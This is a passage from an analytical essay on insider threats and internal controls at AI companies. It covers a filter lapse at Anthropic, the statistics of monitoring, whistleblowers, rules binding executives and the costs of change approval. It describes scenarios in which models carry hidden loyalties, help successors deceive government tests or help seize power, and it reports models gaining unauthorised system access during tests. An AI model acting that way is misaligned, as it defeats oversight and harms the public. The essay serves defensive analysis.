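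thezvi suggests two improvements that would help with people as well as models. Every output should have at least a small random chance of review, however harmless it seems. Monitors should also flag anything they cannot make sense of, as well as anything that matches a known kind of misbehaviour.

### Eleven months without biological filters

The August report also described how Anthropic accidentally exempted a large group of people from its filters. Contractors use the company's human feedback platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but those classifiers did not run on any traffic through these platforms until April 2026.

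Roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic conceded that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even a relatively unsophisticated attacker. Before April 2026, it wrote, such an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example as a red-teamer who tries to provoke a model into harmful answers.

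The cause was a software setting, intended only for internal use, that stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and kept the system from recording what they would have flagged. Nobody could have spotted the problem in the review queue, because nothing from these platforms reached it. The transcripts survived, so Anthropic could go back over them.

It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the period and look for harmful biological content. The Next Web gives the results:

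| | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with content that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

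Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, mainly because most conversations were short. It believes a weapons-maker would need repeated contact over weeks to get help of any real value. thezvi doubts this, because a single good answer could make a large difference to an attacker who is stuck on one problem and knows how to do the rest. The review is still fairly reassuring because it covered short conversations as well as long ones, but it depended on one model's ability to recognise harmful content.

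Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk. After the discovery, the company raised its rating of the risk that its models posed in this area at that time from "very low" to "low". It wrote that the episode suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The report containing that warning gives it some support, describing training-data filters that stayed misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed.

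A rule of equal monitoring would have kept the classifiers on by default and required a list of names to switch them off. Nobody could have sensibly justified exempting 50,000 people hired by other companies. A list of current exemptions, with the number of people and the end date for each, would have made the mistake obvious to anyone who read it.

Staff should also have realized that the recording was broken when it showed no flags month after month, even though red-teamers on the platform were deliberately asking about weapons. The later review flagged an average of more than 100 transcripts a month, though the original classifiers might have flagged more or fewer. Sending a harmless test request that the classifier is known to block, once a day from every type of account, would have revealed the fault sooner.

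Contractors improperly obtained a key to Mythos Preview through the same platforms. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic says it disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps.

### Fifty-four flags

Suppose five of a company's 5,000 staff are misusing their access, and the company has a detector that catches 90 percent of misusers but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag four or five misusers and about 50 honest employees, so only about 8 percent of the people it flags will be misusers.

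The detector catches most misusers and rarely flags honest employees, but most of its flags are still wrong because honest employees outnumber misusers by about a thousand to one. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. If a company monitored only 100 people, and misuse was equally rare among them, each flag would be just as likely to be wrong. But the company would get about one flag instead of 54, so someone would have time to investigate it properly.

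Repeated checks falsely flag more people. If the detector runs monthly and its errors are independent, about 11 percent of honest staff, or more than 550 people, will be falsely flagged at least once in a year.

The table shows other ways to run the checks. The detection rates are invented, except for the factor of 185, which comes from the second stage of Anthropic's internal monitoring. thezvi reports that this stage cut false alarms by about that much, but in two cases also discarded most of the true alarms. Anthropic's figures concern records of what models did, so applying them to employees is only an illustration.

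| Method | Misusers flagged | Honest staff flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector alone | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| A detector with 0.1% false alarms | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| A second check that drops 95% of false flags and 10% of true ones | 4.1 | 2.5 | 62% |
| A second check that cuts false flags by a factor of 185 and loses half the true ones | 2.3 | 0.3 | 89% |
| A decoy that one misuser in five opens, and one honest employee in 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

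The system in the fourth row would look best to an investigator because almost every case it flagged would be real, but it would miss more than half the misusers. A company that judges its monitoring only by the share of its flags that turn out to be right will tend to choose this kind of system, so it also needs to estimate how many misusers it misses. It can't do that from real cases alone, because there are too few. With only five misusers, a detector that has a 60 percent chance of catching each one has an 8 percent chance of catching all five. Exercises in which testers play the insider can provide more data.

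Looking for an innocent explanation first also saves time. A full investigation might take 40 hours, so 54 of them would take one investigator more than a year. Checking whether a flagged employee has an exemption or a support ticket that explains the activity takes minutes and should resolve most cases. The reviewer can do this without knowing the employee's name.

A single flag shouldn't lead to a suspension or a conversation with the employee's manager. If a quick check doesn't explain it, a second reviewer should agree before anyone learns the employee's identity, and the employee should get to explain before the company draws a conclusion. Flags that turn out to be false should not stay on the employee's record, or someone with three of them will begin to look guilty.

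False alarms will also affect some staff much more than others. In Anthropic's review of the contractor transcripts, about 95 percent of the flagged transcripts came from its own teams or from red-teaming exercises. A detector of this kind will keep flagging biologists and security researchers for doing their jobs. Alerts on unusual working hours could also flag a parent who works at night. Companies should count flags by team and by type of employee, and drop rules that keep flagging a group without ever finding misuse.

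### Privacy and trust

Employees have reason to dislike this monitoring, because a complete log would include their personal questions. People ask chatbots about an illness or how to handle a difficult manager, and staff at an AI company may ask the internal model because it is the most convenient one.

The law also limits how companies can monitor staff. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer whose employer had read his messages on a work account, including personal ones, and then dismissed him. The court considers whether an employer told staff about the monitoring in advance, had a legitimate reason for it and could have used a less intrusive method. In Germany, an employer with a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour.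 New York requires employers to give new staff written notice if they monitor email or internet use. A company with offices in several countries may be unable to use the same monitoring system in all of them.

One reply is to monitor systems instead of people. The company would log every action anyone takes on the weights, the live prompts, the training data, users' conversations and the most powerful internal models. It would not monitor employees' private messages, keystrokes or personal phones. Staff could have consumer accounts for personal questions, with the same privacy terms as any other customer. This gives up some information, because a grudge or a gambling debt is more likely to appear in private messages than in an access log. But such clues are weak, and looking for them would mean collecting a great deal of information about honest employees.

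Research on monitoring at work partly supports this narrower approach. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 restaurants that adopted software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell and productivity rose, mostly because existing workers changed their behaviour. *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023) found that monitoring could make people more likely to break rules, because they felt less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker when people thought their employer treated them fairly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2023) found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and some evidence that it increases stress. Workers had better attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

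None of this research concerns AI companies, and much of it is about how hard people work rather than whether they commit misconduct. The restaurant study is the most relevant because its software looked for a particular kind of misconduct in sales records. It suggests that narrow monitoring can deter ordinary dishonesty, but it provides little evidence about whether monitoring would deter a recruited spy.

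Keeping staff's trust may be harder than complying with the law. Researchers with rare skills can move to a company that watches them less, and those who stay may hesitate to try unusual experiments or ask a model an awkward question about safety. Treating staff and users alike helps a little, since a company that reads its customers' flagged conversations can't easily argue that its own staff should be exempt. But it helps only if the rules also cover senior people, because junior staff will soon notice any exemption for them.

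### Employees who report wrongdoing

The most serious objection is that monitoring could deter whistleblowers. An employee who suspects that the company is hiding a dangerous test result may look for documents outside their own area, save copies and contact someone outside the company. In access logs, this looks very much like theft. Even if it triggers no alert, executives could later search the logs to find out who spoke to a regulator. Employees who know this may keep quiet, and the company would lose one of its best sources of information about insider threats, since colleagues often notice a problem before any software detects it.

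Companies can restrict how the logs are used. A written rule could forbid searches meant to identify someone who raised a concern, and the audit team could check the monitoring team's searches against it. Reporting channels should run outside the monitored systems, preferably to a recipient the company does not employ. The company also has to promise not to retaliate. Anthropic's updated policy on this, published in March 2026, covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The update added reporting channels and let staff ask informally whether something might be a breach.

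These protections are weaker in practice than on paper, even with the backing of the whistleblower provisions in California's SB 53. Employees usually can't verify that a channel is unmonitored, and the people who write the rules on searching logs may be the ones an employee wants to report. Employees have more reason to trust the arrangement if an outsider holds a record of every search and who made it.

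Good logs can also help whistleblowers. An employee who says a manager switched off a filter or ignored a warning has a much stronger case if the log recorded it and the manager could not have edited the entry.

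## The case for controls that bind executives and can be checked from outside

Suppose the person who wants the assistant to recommend Northmere Bank is the company's chief executive. An engineer who hears that the company has signed a deal will edit the system prompt, and a reviewer who has also heard about the deal will approve the change. The administrators who could override a block in the release system work for the chief executive, and so does the team that reads the monitoring alerts.

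On this view, the most dangerous insiders are those who can order the controls switched off. Its supporters want rules that no executive can waive alone and evidence of compliance that outsiders can check, because the staff who would normally report a breach may work for the person responsible.

### Why ordinary controls stop short of the top

Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can override security controls and may also influence the company's internal reviews. That weakens two-person approval, because an approver whose pay and job depend on the person asking has little freedom to refuse.

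Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous. These cases show that executives sometimes break the law on a large scale and that many subordinates go along with it, though none involved AI or a breach of computer security. Banerjee and Aarne also expect the temptation to grow if a company suddenly develops much more powerful AI, but they consider foreign states more likely than insiders to tamper with a model.

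A large scheme has usually needed many participants, any of whom might report it. Suppose a plan needs ten employees, and each has a 20 percent chance of refusing and reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If the plan needs only two employees, that chance rises to 64 percent. If AI agents can do all the work and never report it, the plan no longer needs any employees who might.

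### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar take this reasoning much further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought. They argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power over a country, including an established democracy. The AI they have in mind would surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, hacking and planning political strategy. They think the people most likely to seize power this way are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

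Rulers have always needed help from people who could refuse it. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic one after widespread discontent. A ruler with AI that could replace soldiers, officials and workers would depend much less on their consent.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. One is that an AI workforce could have a singular loyalty, meaning that it openly obeys one leader or a small group. In one of their scenarios, a company trains AI engineers to follow any legal instruction. Some staff ask for ethical limits as well, but managers reject them, arguing that they would reduce productivity. The AI engineers will then obey an order to build a hidden loyalty into the next model if no law forbids it. The managers need not have planned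 anything sinister when they rejected the limits.

A chief executive could also tell the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive, and those models could do the same to their successors. Eventually a government might buy one of these systems to run its weapons. The government's tests could come too late, because the models that helped build the system might already be trying to help it pass. Davidson suggests in the interview that 10 percent of systems being disloyal could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during a crisis.

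The third possibility is exclusive access, where a few people can use capabilities that nobody else has. Forethought expects companies to restrict their most dangerous models to fewer employees, while chief executives demand unmonitored access for themselves, perhaps arguing that it makes them more productive. Letting very few people copy the weights, as RAND advises, makes theft harder, but if a company also let very few people use its models, fewer people would be able to notice what an executive was doing with them.

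Forethought wants security that withstands even the most senior insiders. It recommends the following:

- Different human teams should control different stages of development, even once AI could do all the work, and several people should review the code.
- The company should hash the weights immediately after training and keep the hash in several safe places. An executive who replaced the model would then have to change every copy of the record too.
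- Staff should reach unfiltered models only through a monitored interface or with several people's permission. Better still, the company could avoid training such models.
- A test team should try to obtain an unfiltered model and plant a secret loyalty, under conditions as realistic as possible.

Other recommendations would give more people the knowledge and power to object. They include having a strong independent board, protecting whistleblowers, and telling trusted outsiders what the company's models can do and how it uses its computing power. Forethought also wants employees and auditors to have the company's best AI research tools, so that an executive cannot use them to create a loyalty that nobody else is equipped to find.

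### Weak models, final authority and existing limits

Forethought concedes that all three risks depend on AI far more capable than the models of April 2025. In 2026, Banerjee and Aarne made a similar judgement about sophisticated secret loyalties. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and that category would presumably include a secret loyalty.

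Supporters of early action reply that companies need these controls before AI can help with a coup, and that rules take time to design. The number of human witnesses is also falling as AI does more of the work. Banerjee and Aarne cite the creator of Claude Code, who reported that AI wrote all of his code contributions in December 2025.

Much executive misconduct doesn't require advanced AI. A chief executive can order the Northmere line today, or ask to see a journalist's conversations with the assistant. These ordinary abuses are enough to justify an approval rule and an independent log. The more expensive measures, such as keeping human teams at every stage after AI could replace them, depend more on the argument about coups.

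Rules for executives can treat adding protection differently from removing it. A chief executive could be free to stop a model, restrict access or restore an approved version without asking anyone, and need outside consent only to switch a protection off. This responds to another objection, that a company needs someone with final authority. If an assistant is recommending a dangerous dose of medicine, the chief executive could act without waiting for a board committee to meet.

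The chief executive would also keep control of business decisions. A deal with Northmere may be legal, and the rule would only prevent the company from carrying it out in secret. However, some legitimate decisions will take longer, and a person with a veto may use it to win an argument about strategy.

Boards and courts already constrain executives. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, but they can act only on what they know, and much of that comes from the executives they supervise. Prosecutors can bring charges, but often only after the harm has occurred. Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen all had boards, and courts convicted executives or managers from all three companies after the damage was done.

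The law is also less clear for AI than for accounting fraud. Banerjee and Aarne say that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To their knowledge, no court has tested whether that law covers an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

The hardest objection to answer is that an executive powerful enough to switch off ordinary controls may be able to switch off these too. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. It replies that a leader cannot unilaterally change contracts with a government or end government oversight, and that removing a safeguard is harder to justify when it imposes little burden. It also expects that many leaders would abuse an easy opening but would not spend months creating one.

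That last reply is plausible, though Forethought has little direct evidence for it. If it is right, even removable controls would do a lot of good. But against a leader who has already decided to seize power, they would mainly provide a warning, which would have to reach someone able to act on it.

### What AI companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, recommends that developers of sufficiently powerful AI be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Controls on internal use would probably have to bind staff "up to and including the company's CEO". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi welcomed the recommendation when it appeared in an earlier version of the policy.

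The recommendation applies only above a capability threshold. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if the speed of AI progress doubled and automated research was plausibly a substantial cause.

It is also not a unilateral commitment. Anthropic's general reason for not committing unilaterally is that a careful developer that paused alone could fall behind less careful ones. That is a reasonable argument against pausing training alone, but a weaker one against controls on executives, because requiring a second signature before the chief executive could use an unfiltered model would hardly put a company at a disadvantage.

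Anthropic does make some conditional commitments. If it has a model above the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong safety argument similar to what it recommends, and will delay development as needed. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are containing the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

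The company can also change the policy. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *responsible scaling policy v3*, points out that it always could. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The chief executive can therefore rewrite the policy only with the board's agreement. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December 2026.

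Anthropic's present protections are much narrower than its recommendation. According to its *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the company's AI Safety Level 3 protections do not cover threats from sophisticated insiders. The term "sophisticated" is misleading, because Anthropic applies it to anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, regardless of skill. This group includes the staff best placed to steal the weights. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the same limits in its risk assessment of Mythos Preview.

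Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That day, it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Anthropic said the threat it had in mind was many people getting help with weapons from an unfiltered model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, than through stolen weights. It also argued that employees added little to the risk because relatively few of them could steal the weights. This argument is defensible for weapons, but it barely applies to an executive who wants to change the model's behaviour, since that requires no theft.

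The definition has also led to a public dispute about cloud providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models in their data centres, and a critic argued that some of their executives can access machines that process the weights. Read literally, the definition makes those executives sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic would not have to protect its weights against them, even though some of their employers compete with it.

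Someone at Anthropic replied that they had understood the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and did not know why the company had worded it differently. On that reading, Anthropic must protect its weights against cloud staff who have physical access but no authorisation, and the respondent had the impression that it does. The critic doubted this, because physical access to a machine makes many attacks possible. Another participant pointed out that AWS designed its hardware so that its own staff could not read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. The participants did not reach agreement.

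Other companies' documents mention insiders more briefly. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which calls for safeguards that withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)". They also cite version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which gives examples of precautions for important internal uses where a model might undermine human control. OpenAI's wording covers a dishonest employee, but Google DeepMind's is about a misbehaving model, and neither passage mentions executives.

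Meta, xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Delaney and colleagues read those commitments as recognising insider threats, but the commitments are voluntary and let each company choose its own controls.

### What the law requires

| | Duties concerning insiders and internal use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
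| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | "Protect against insider threats", including models that copy themselves out or commit sabotage. Describe all security measures to the European AI Office, and how the company has used the model, including to develop other models | Binds only companies that sign it |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". Review precautions before using a model extensively inside the company. Report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Sets no minimum standard for the framework |
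| New York's RAISE Act | Substantially the same as SB 53 | The same |

The quoted duties come from Delaney and colleagues. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act less clearly covers purely internal use, but signatories of the Code accept a definition of "use" that includes their own use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. A company that does not sign must still show that it complies with the Act.

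None of these texts requires a specific control on the chief executive. The California and New York laws mostly hold a company to its own plan, so a company that promises less has less to comply with. If a company writes that it will notify its directors whenever an executive overrides a safeguard, it has to do so.

The laws also require companies to report some incidents. Under SB 53, a company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on severity. Quietly adding an advertisement to a system prompt would probably not count as a reportable incident under either.

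Federal law could replace some of these rules. A draft federal bill written by Anthropic had leaked by October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) said the bill would override so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

### Letting outsiders check

The confidential annex that Delaney and colleagues propose for regulators could cover executives as well as other staff. It could list every control that one person can waive, along with that person's position and how often the control was waived in the past quarter. Software should produce the count, because an executive who has waived a control may also approve the report. Delaney and colleagues caution that the usefulness of such reports depends on how well the regulator can assess them.

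An outside reviewer can investigate in more depth. Anthropic's policy requires at least one external review when a Risk Report covers models above the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewer and can request a review at other times.

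These rules make it harder for a chief executive to choose a friendly reviewer. But the reviewer assesses a report that the company wrote, and might never hear about a control that an executive secretly switched off. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of its compliance with the policy, but this covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

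Most outside review still happens only if the company invites it. In August 2026, after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic said it was planning an independent review with METR. Such reviews can be very useful, but a company with something to hide can choose not to invite reviewers.

Publishing system prompts, as xAI has done for Grok, lets anyone check them for suspicious instructions. If a published prompt told the assistant to mention Northmere Bank first, a journalist would probably hear about it within days. However, a company could publish one prompt and run another. An auditor can check for this by comparing the hashes of the live and published prompts. The auditor can also privately read any instructions that must stay secret because they would help attackers.

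This check covers only the prompt. An executive who knows that outsiders read the prompt can have the same preference trained into the model instead, where it is much harder to find.

Employees may be the only people who know about such an order. SB 53 protects certain staff of AI developers from retaliation if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and tell their officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director accused in a report.

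The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and many engineers. Someone who reported the Northmere line would also struggle to call it a catastrophic risk. Other employment laws may protect that person, but they would have to work out which one applies before reporting.

Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and gives them a choice of recipients. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy does not require this for reports about the chief executive, which seems a strange omission given its advice to the industry. It also forbids non-disparagement agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

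Anthropic also gives at least 200 employees its Risk Reports without redactions. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance received them. Anthropic narrowed access partly to protect highly sensitive information as the company grew. With 200 readers, an executive would still find it difficult to insert a false statement unnoticed, provided some of those readers know the facts.

### Binding a chief executive in practice

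A workable rule needs a short list of actions that count as overrides. It might include changing a live prompt without review, exempting someone from filters or logging, copying the weights, and altering the rule itself. Suppose the chief executive wants the Northmere line to go live at once, without the usual review:

1. The release system classes the request as an override and holds it.
2. Two people must approve it with cryptographic keys stored on separate devices. At least one of them is someone the chief executive cannot dismiss alone, such as a security officer whose removal needs a vote of the independent directors.
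3. The software sends the request to those directors as soon as it arrives, with the reason given and the names of the approvers. Nobody on the chief executive's staff has to forward it.
4. The system copies the log entry to an organisation outside the company before it carries out the change.
5. The override expires after a day. Extending it requires new approvals.

The second step depends on who holds the keys. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a keyholder who works for the chief executive would give in to improper pressure 50 percent of the time, and an independent keyholder 10 percent of the time. Suppose also that each keyholder can be reached in an emergency 90 percent of the time, and that they all act independently of one another.

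| Who must approve | Chance that an improper request succeeds | Chance that enough keyholders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of three subordinates | 50% | 97% |
| Any two of three people, one of them independent | 30% | 97% |
| One independent person and one of two subordinates | 7.5% | 89% |
| One of two independent people and one of two subordinates | 14% | 98% |

Adding one independent person to the group helps only moderately, because the chief executive can get approval from the other two. Requiring that person's approval helps much more, but the company then can't proceed when the person is unreachable. A second independent keyholder solves most of that problem, but also gives the chief executive another person to persuade. This reasoning generously assumes that each person decides independently, when a persuasive executive may convince everyone with the same story.

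The dismissal rule has to cover indirect pressure as well. A chief executive who cannot fire a keyholder may still cut that person's bonus or move the job to another department. If a keyholder leaves, the independent directors should choose the successor who receives the key. Otherwise the chief executive could wait for a resignation.

Notifying the board is useful only if some directors are willing to act. A founder who controls most of the votes can often replace the directors, so at such a company the notice might also need to go to a regulator or an outside trustee. Directors should receive few enough notices to read them all. If they get 50 a week, the company has put too much on the list or is overriding its controls too often.

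The outside copy of the log protects against a chief executive who orders the internal one deleted. Hashes alone would show that someone had altered the log, but could not restore the missing entries, which would require a full encrypted copy. Splitting the decryption key between the independent directors and the outside organisation would keep users' conversations private in normal times, although any second copy gives thieves another target. The outside organisation should also raise an alarm if the copies stop arriving.

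The administrators who maintain the release system could still build a way around these controls if the chief executive told them to. The rule should therefore require the same two approvals for changes to the system and let administrators contact the independent directors directly. The chief executive would then need help from several people, any of whom could report the order.

A company could test these controls once a year. With the directors' knowledge, the chief executive would ask an administrator who did not know about the test to switch off a log for an hour and tell no one. The directors would then see whether the administrator refused and how long a report of the request took to reach them.

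## The case for keeping access broad

Reviews, filters, logs and outside approvals take time, and nearly everyone who waits for them is honest. Some people therefore think an AI company should let many of its staff change its systems, choose those staff carefully, and focus on noticing and undoing mistakes. They argue that slow repairs and clumsy releases hurt users far more often than dishonest staff do, and that controls meant to stop dishonest staff make both of those problems worse.

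### What waiting costs

Approval delays affect researchers first. A researcher who adjusts an experiment 20 times a day and waits half an hour for each approval would spend ten hours a day waiting. Even Google, which has strict release controls, considers this kind of work poorly suited to review before deployment.

Restricting access also slows repairs. An engineer who can fix a fault alone at two in the morning will usually be quicker than one who has to wake a colleague. Emergency access shortens the wait, but somebody still has to grant it.

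*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a study by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, covered more than a million changes that financial firms made to their live systems in 2019 and found that 1.6 percent caused an incident. At that rate, a company that makes 10,000 changes a year would have 160 incidents. If finding an approver added half an hour to each repair, approvals would add 80 hours of disruption a year.

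In the earlier example, 200 people had direct access and the yearly chance of abuse was 18 percent. If staff notice and undo a malicious change within two days, abuse causes about nine hours of harm in an average year. Approvals would cause about nine times as much harm as they could prevent, even if they stopped every abuse.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. Only 14 percent of the incidents in the FCA's data affected customers, and counting only those reduces the 80 hours to 11, roughly the same as the harm from abuse. If nobody notices the tampering for a month, as could easily happen with the line about Northmere Bank, the average harm from abuse rises to 130 hours a year. Fast repair also doesn't help with theft or snooping, because a rollback can't retrieve a stolen copy or make someone forget what they have read.

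Careful hiring does help with theft and snooping. If better vetting halved each person's yearly chance of abuse, from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, the chance of at least one abuse among the 200 people would fall from 18 to 9.5 percent. Without better vetting, review that misses 30 percent of bad changes would reduce the 18 percent to 5.8 percent, but review covers only changes, not theft or snooping. A company worried mainly about stolen weights might reasonably spend its next pound on vetting. But halving the rate is a generous assumption, because vetting cannot predict who will have debts or a grudge in three years.

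### What the DORA surveys found

The best-known evidence for speed comes from DORA, a research group at Google that surveys people who build and run software. Almost 1,000 people took part in the survey behind DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019). The researchers sorted them into four groups according to how their teams released software. These are the typical answers from the best and worst groups:

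| | Elite performers | Low performers |
|---|---|---|
| How often they release | Several times a day | Once every one to six months |
| Time for finished code to go live | Less than a day | One to six months |
| Time to restore service after a failure | Less than an hour | A week to a month |
| Share of changes that fail | 0–15% | 46–60% |

The fastest teams also had the fewest failures. In *State Of Dev Ops Report*, the software engineer Martin Fowler calls this one of the survey's most striking results and writes that high throughput "does not come at the cost of system stability".

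DORA also found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisations required an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, to approve every significant change. It found no evidence that formal approval was linked to fewer failed changes.

DORA's explanation is that extra approvals slow teams down, so they put more into each release, and large releases are riskier. Suppose each change has a 1.6 percent chance of causing an incident. A release that bundles 50 of them has a 55 percent chance of containing at least one bad change, and engineers then have to search through 50 changes to find the cause. If the team releases the same changes one at a time, it gets just as many faults but knows which change caused each one.

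Forsgren, Humble and Kim had reached a similar conclusion in their book *Accelerate*. They found that external approval was correlated with slower releases and slower repairs, but not with the share of changes that failed. They called it "worse than having no change approval process at all". According to *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, an article by Octopus Deploy, which sells release software, their data came from surveys between 2014 and 2017.

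There are several reasons for caution about the 2.6 figure:

- DORA recruited people through mailing lists, social media and its own and its sponsors' contacts, then asked them to pass the survey on. DORA acknowledges that this probably limits the sample to organisations already familiar with the methods it studies.
- Respondents described their own teams, and DORA did not check their answers against release records.
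- Low performers made up 12 percent of the sample, or about 120 people.
- Two of the four measures are about speed. A team that waits a week for a committee will score badly on those even if the committee does excellent work.
- The survey shows a correlation at one point in time. Octopus Deploy mentions that some companies set up approval boards after a series of failed releases, in which case the failures came before the board.

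The finding on failed changes is more relevant to safety than the 2.6 figure, because slowness alone cannot produce it. But DORA counts a change as failed if it degrades the service and needs repair, so a line that quietly recommends Northmere Bank would not count as a failure. Neither study measured whether approval deters or catches dishonest staff.

### Committees and colleagues

DORA agrees that no individual should control a change from beginning to end. It recommends that another member of the same team review every change, with automated tests to catch errors early. Read-only production requires something close to this, with the release system enforcing the review. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* adds that the normal process should be fast and reliable enough for emergencies too.

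The evidence is therefore much stronger against slow committees than against review by a colleague. In the 2019 survey, people who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. So an AI company may gain a good deal just by telling its engineers which changes need approval, who approves them, and how long approval normally takes.

The FCA's data on actual changes also cast doubt on committees. Change advisory boards approved more than 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none in 2019. Yet 3.8 percent of major changes caused an incident, more than twice the overall rate. Major changes are harder to get right, so this does not prove that the boards were useless. Engineers may also prepare more carefully when they expect questions from a board. But a board that never rejects a change is unlikely to stop an insider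 with a plausible story.

The same review offers less support for dropping controls altogether. Firms whose change governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents. The FCA also warned that peer review and manual testing are prone to human error. Forrester's *The New Change Management* similarly found that good change management correlated strongly with keeping services running, but sending every change to a board did not.

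A reviewer on the same team, who works on the assistant, can ask the same afternoon who agreed to mention Northmere, whereas a board might see the line on Thursday as item 31 of 40. But a teammate is a weaker safeguard against insider threats in one respect, being more likely to be the author's friend or to need a favour in return next week. A company could reduce this risk without losing speed by having software pick the reviewer at random from everyone qualified.

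### What secrecy between teams costs

Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of the protections they want impose "significant productivity taxes", and they call for research into versions that hinder developers less. No AI company appears to have published figures on the lost productivity, so neither side can say whether it amounts to 2 percent of researchers' time or 20. A company could measure it fairly easily. DORA suggests recording how long changes wait for approval, and a company could do the same for requests to see data or weights.

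Banerjee and Aarne admit that dividing knowledge between teams can weaken data filters and concentrate power in a few people, and waiting times would not show these harms. Suppose the data pipeline has five stages, each with its own team, and only three senior people can see all of it. There are ten pairs of stages, and those three are the only people who can see a fault that arises from how two stages interact, and the only ones who could easily hide it.

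Open discussion seems to help ordinary software teams as well. DORA's 2019 survey found better performance in teams where people felt safe to take risks and admit problems. DORA's report quotes Kripa Krishnan, who used to run Google's disaster recovery tests, on the need to "accept system and process failures as a means of learning". Staff who expect suspicion after every mistake may hide the next one, which would make it harder for investigators to tell accidents from sabotage.

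This is a good argument for letting many people see how a system works, but a weaker one for letting them all change it, because an engineer with read-only access can still notice a problem and propose a correction. The main conflict between broad access and security is over secrets such as training methods, which a spy can steal just by reading them.

### More code than people can read

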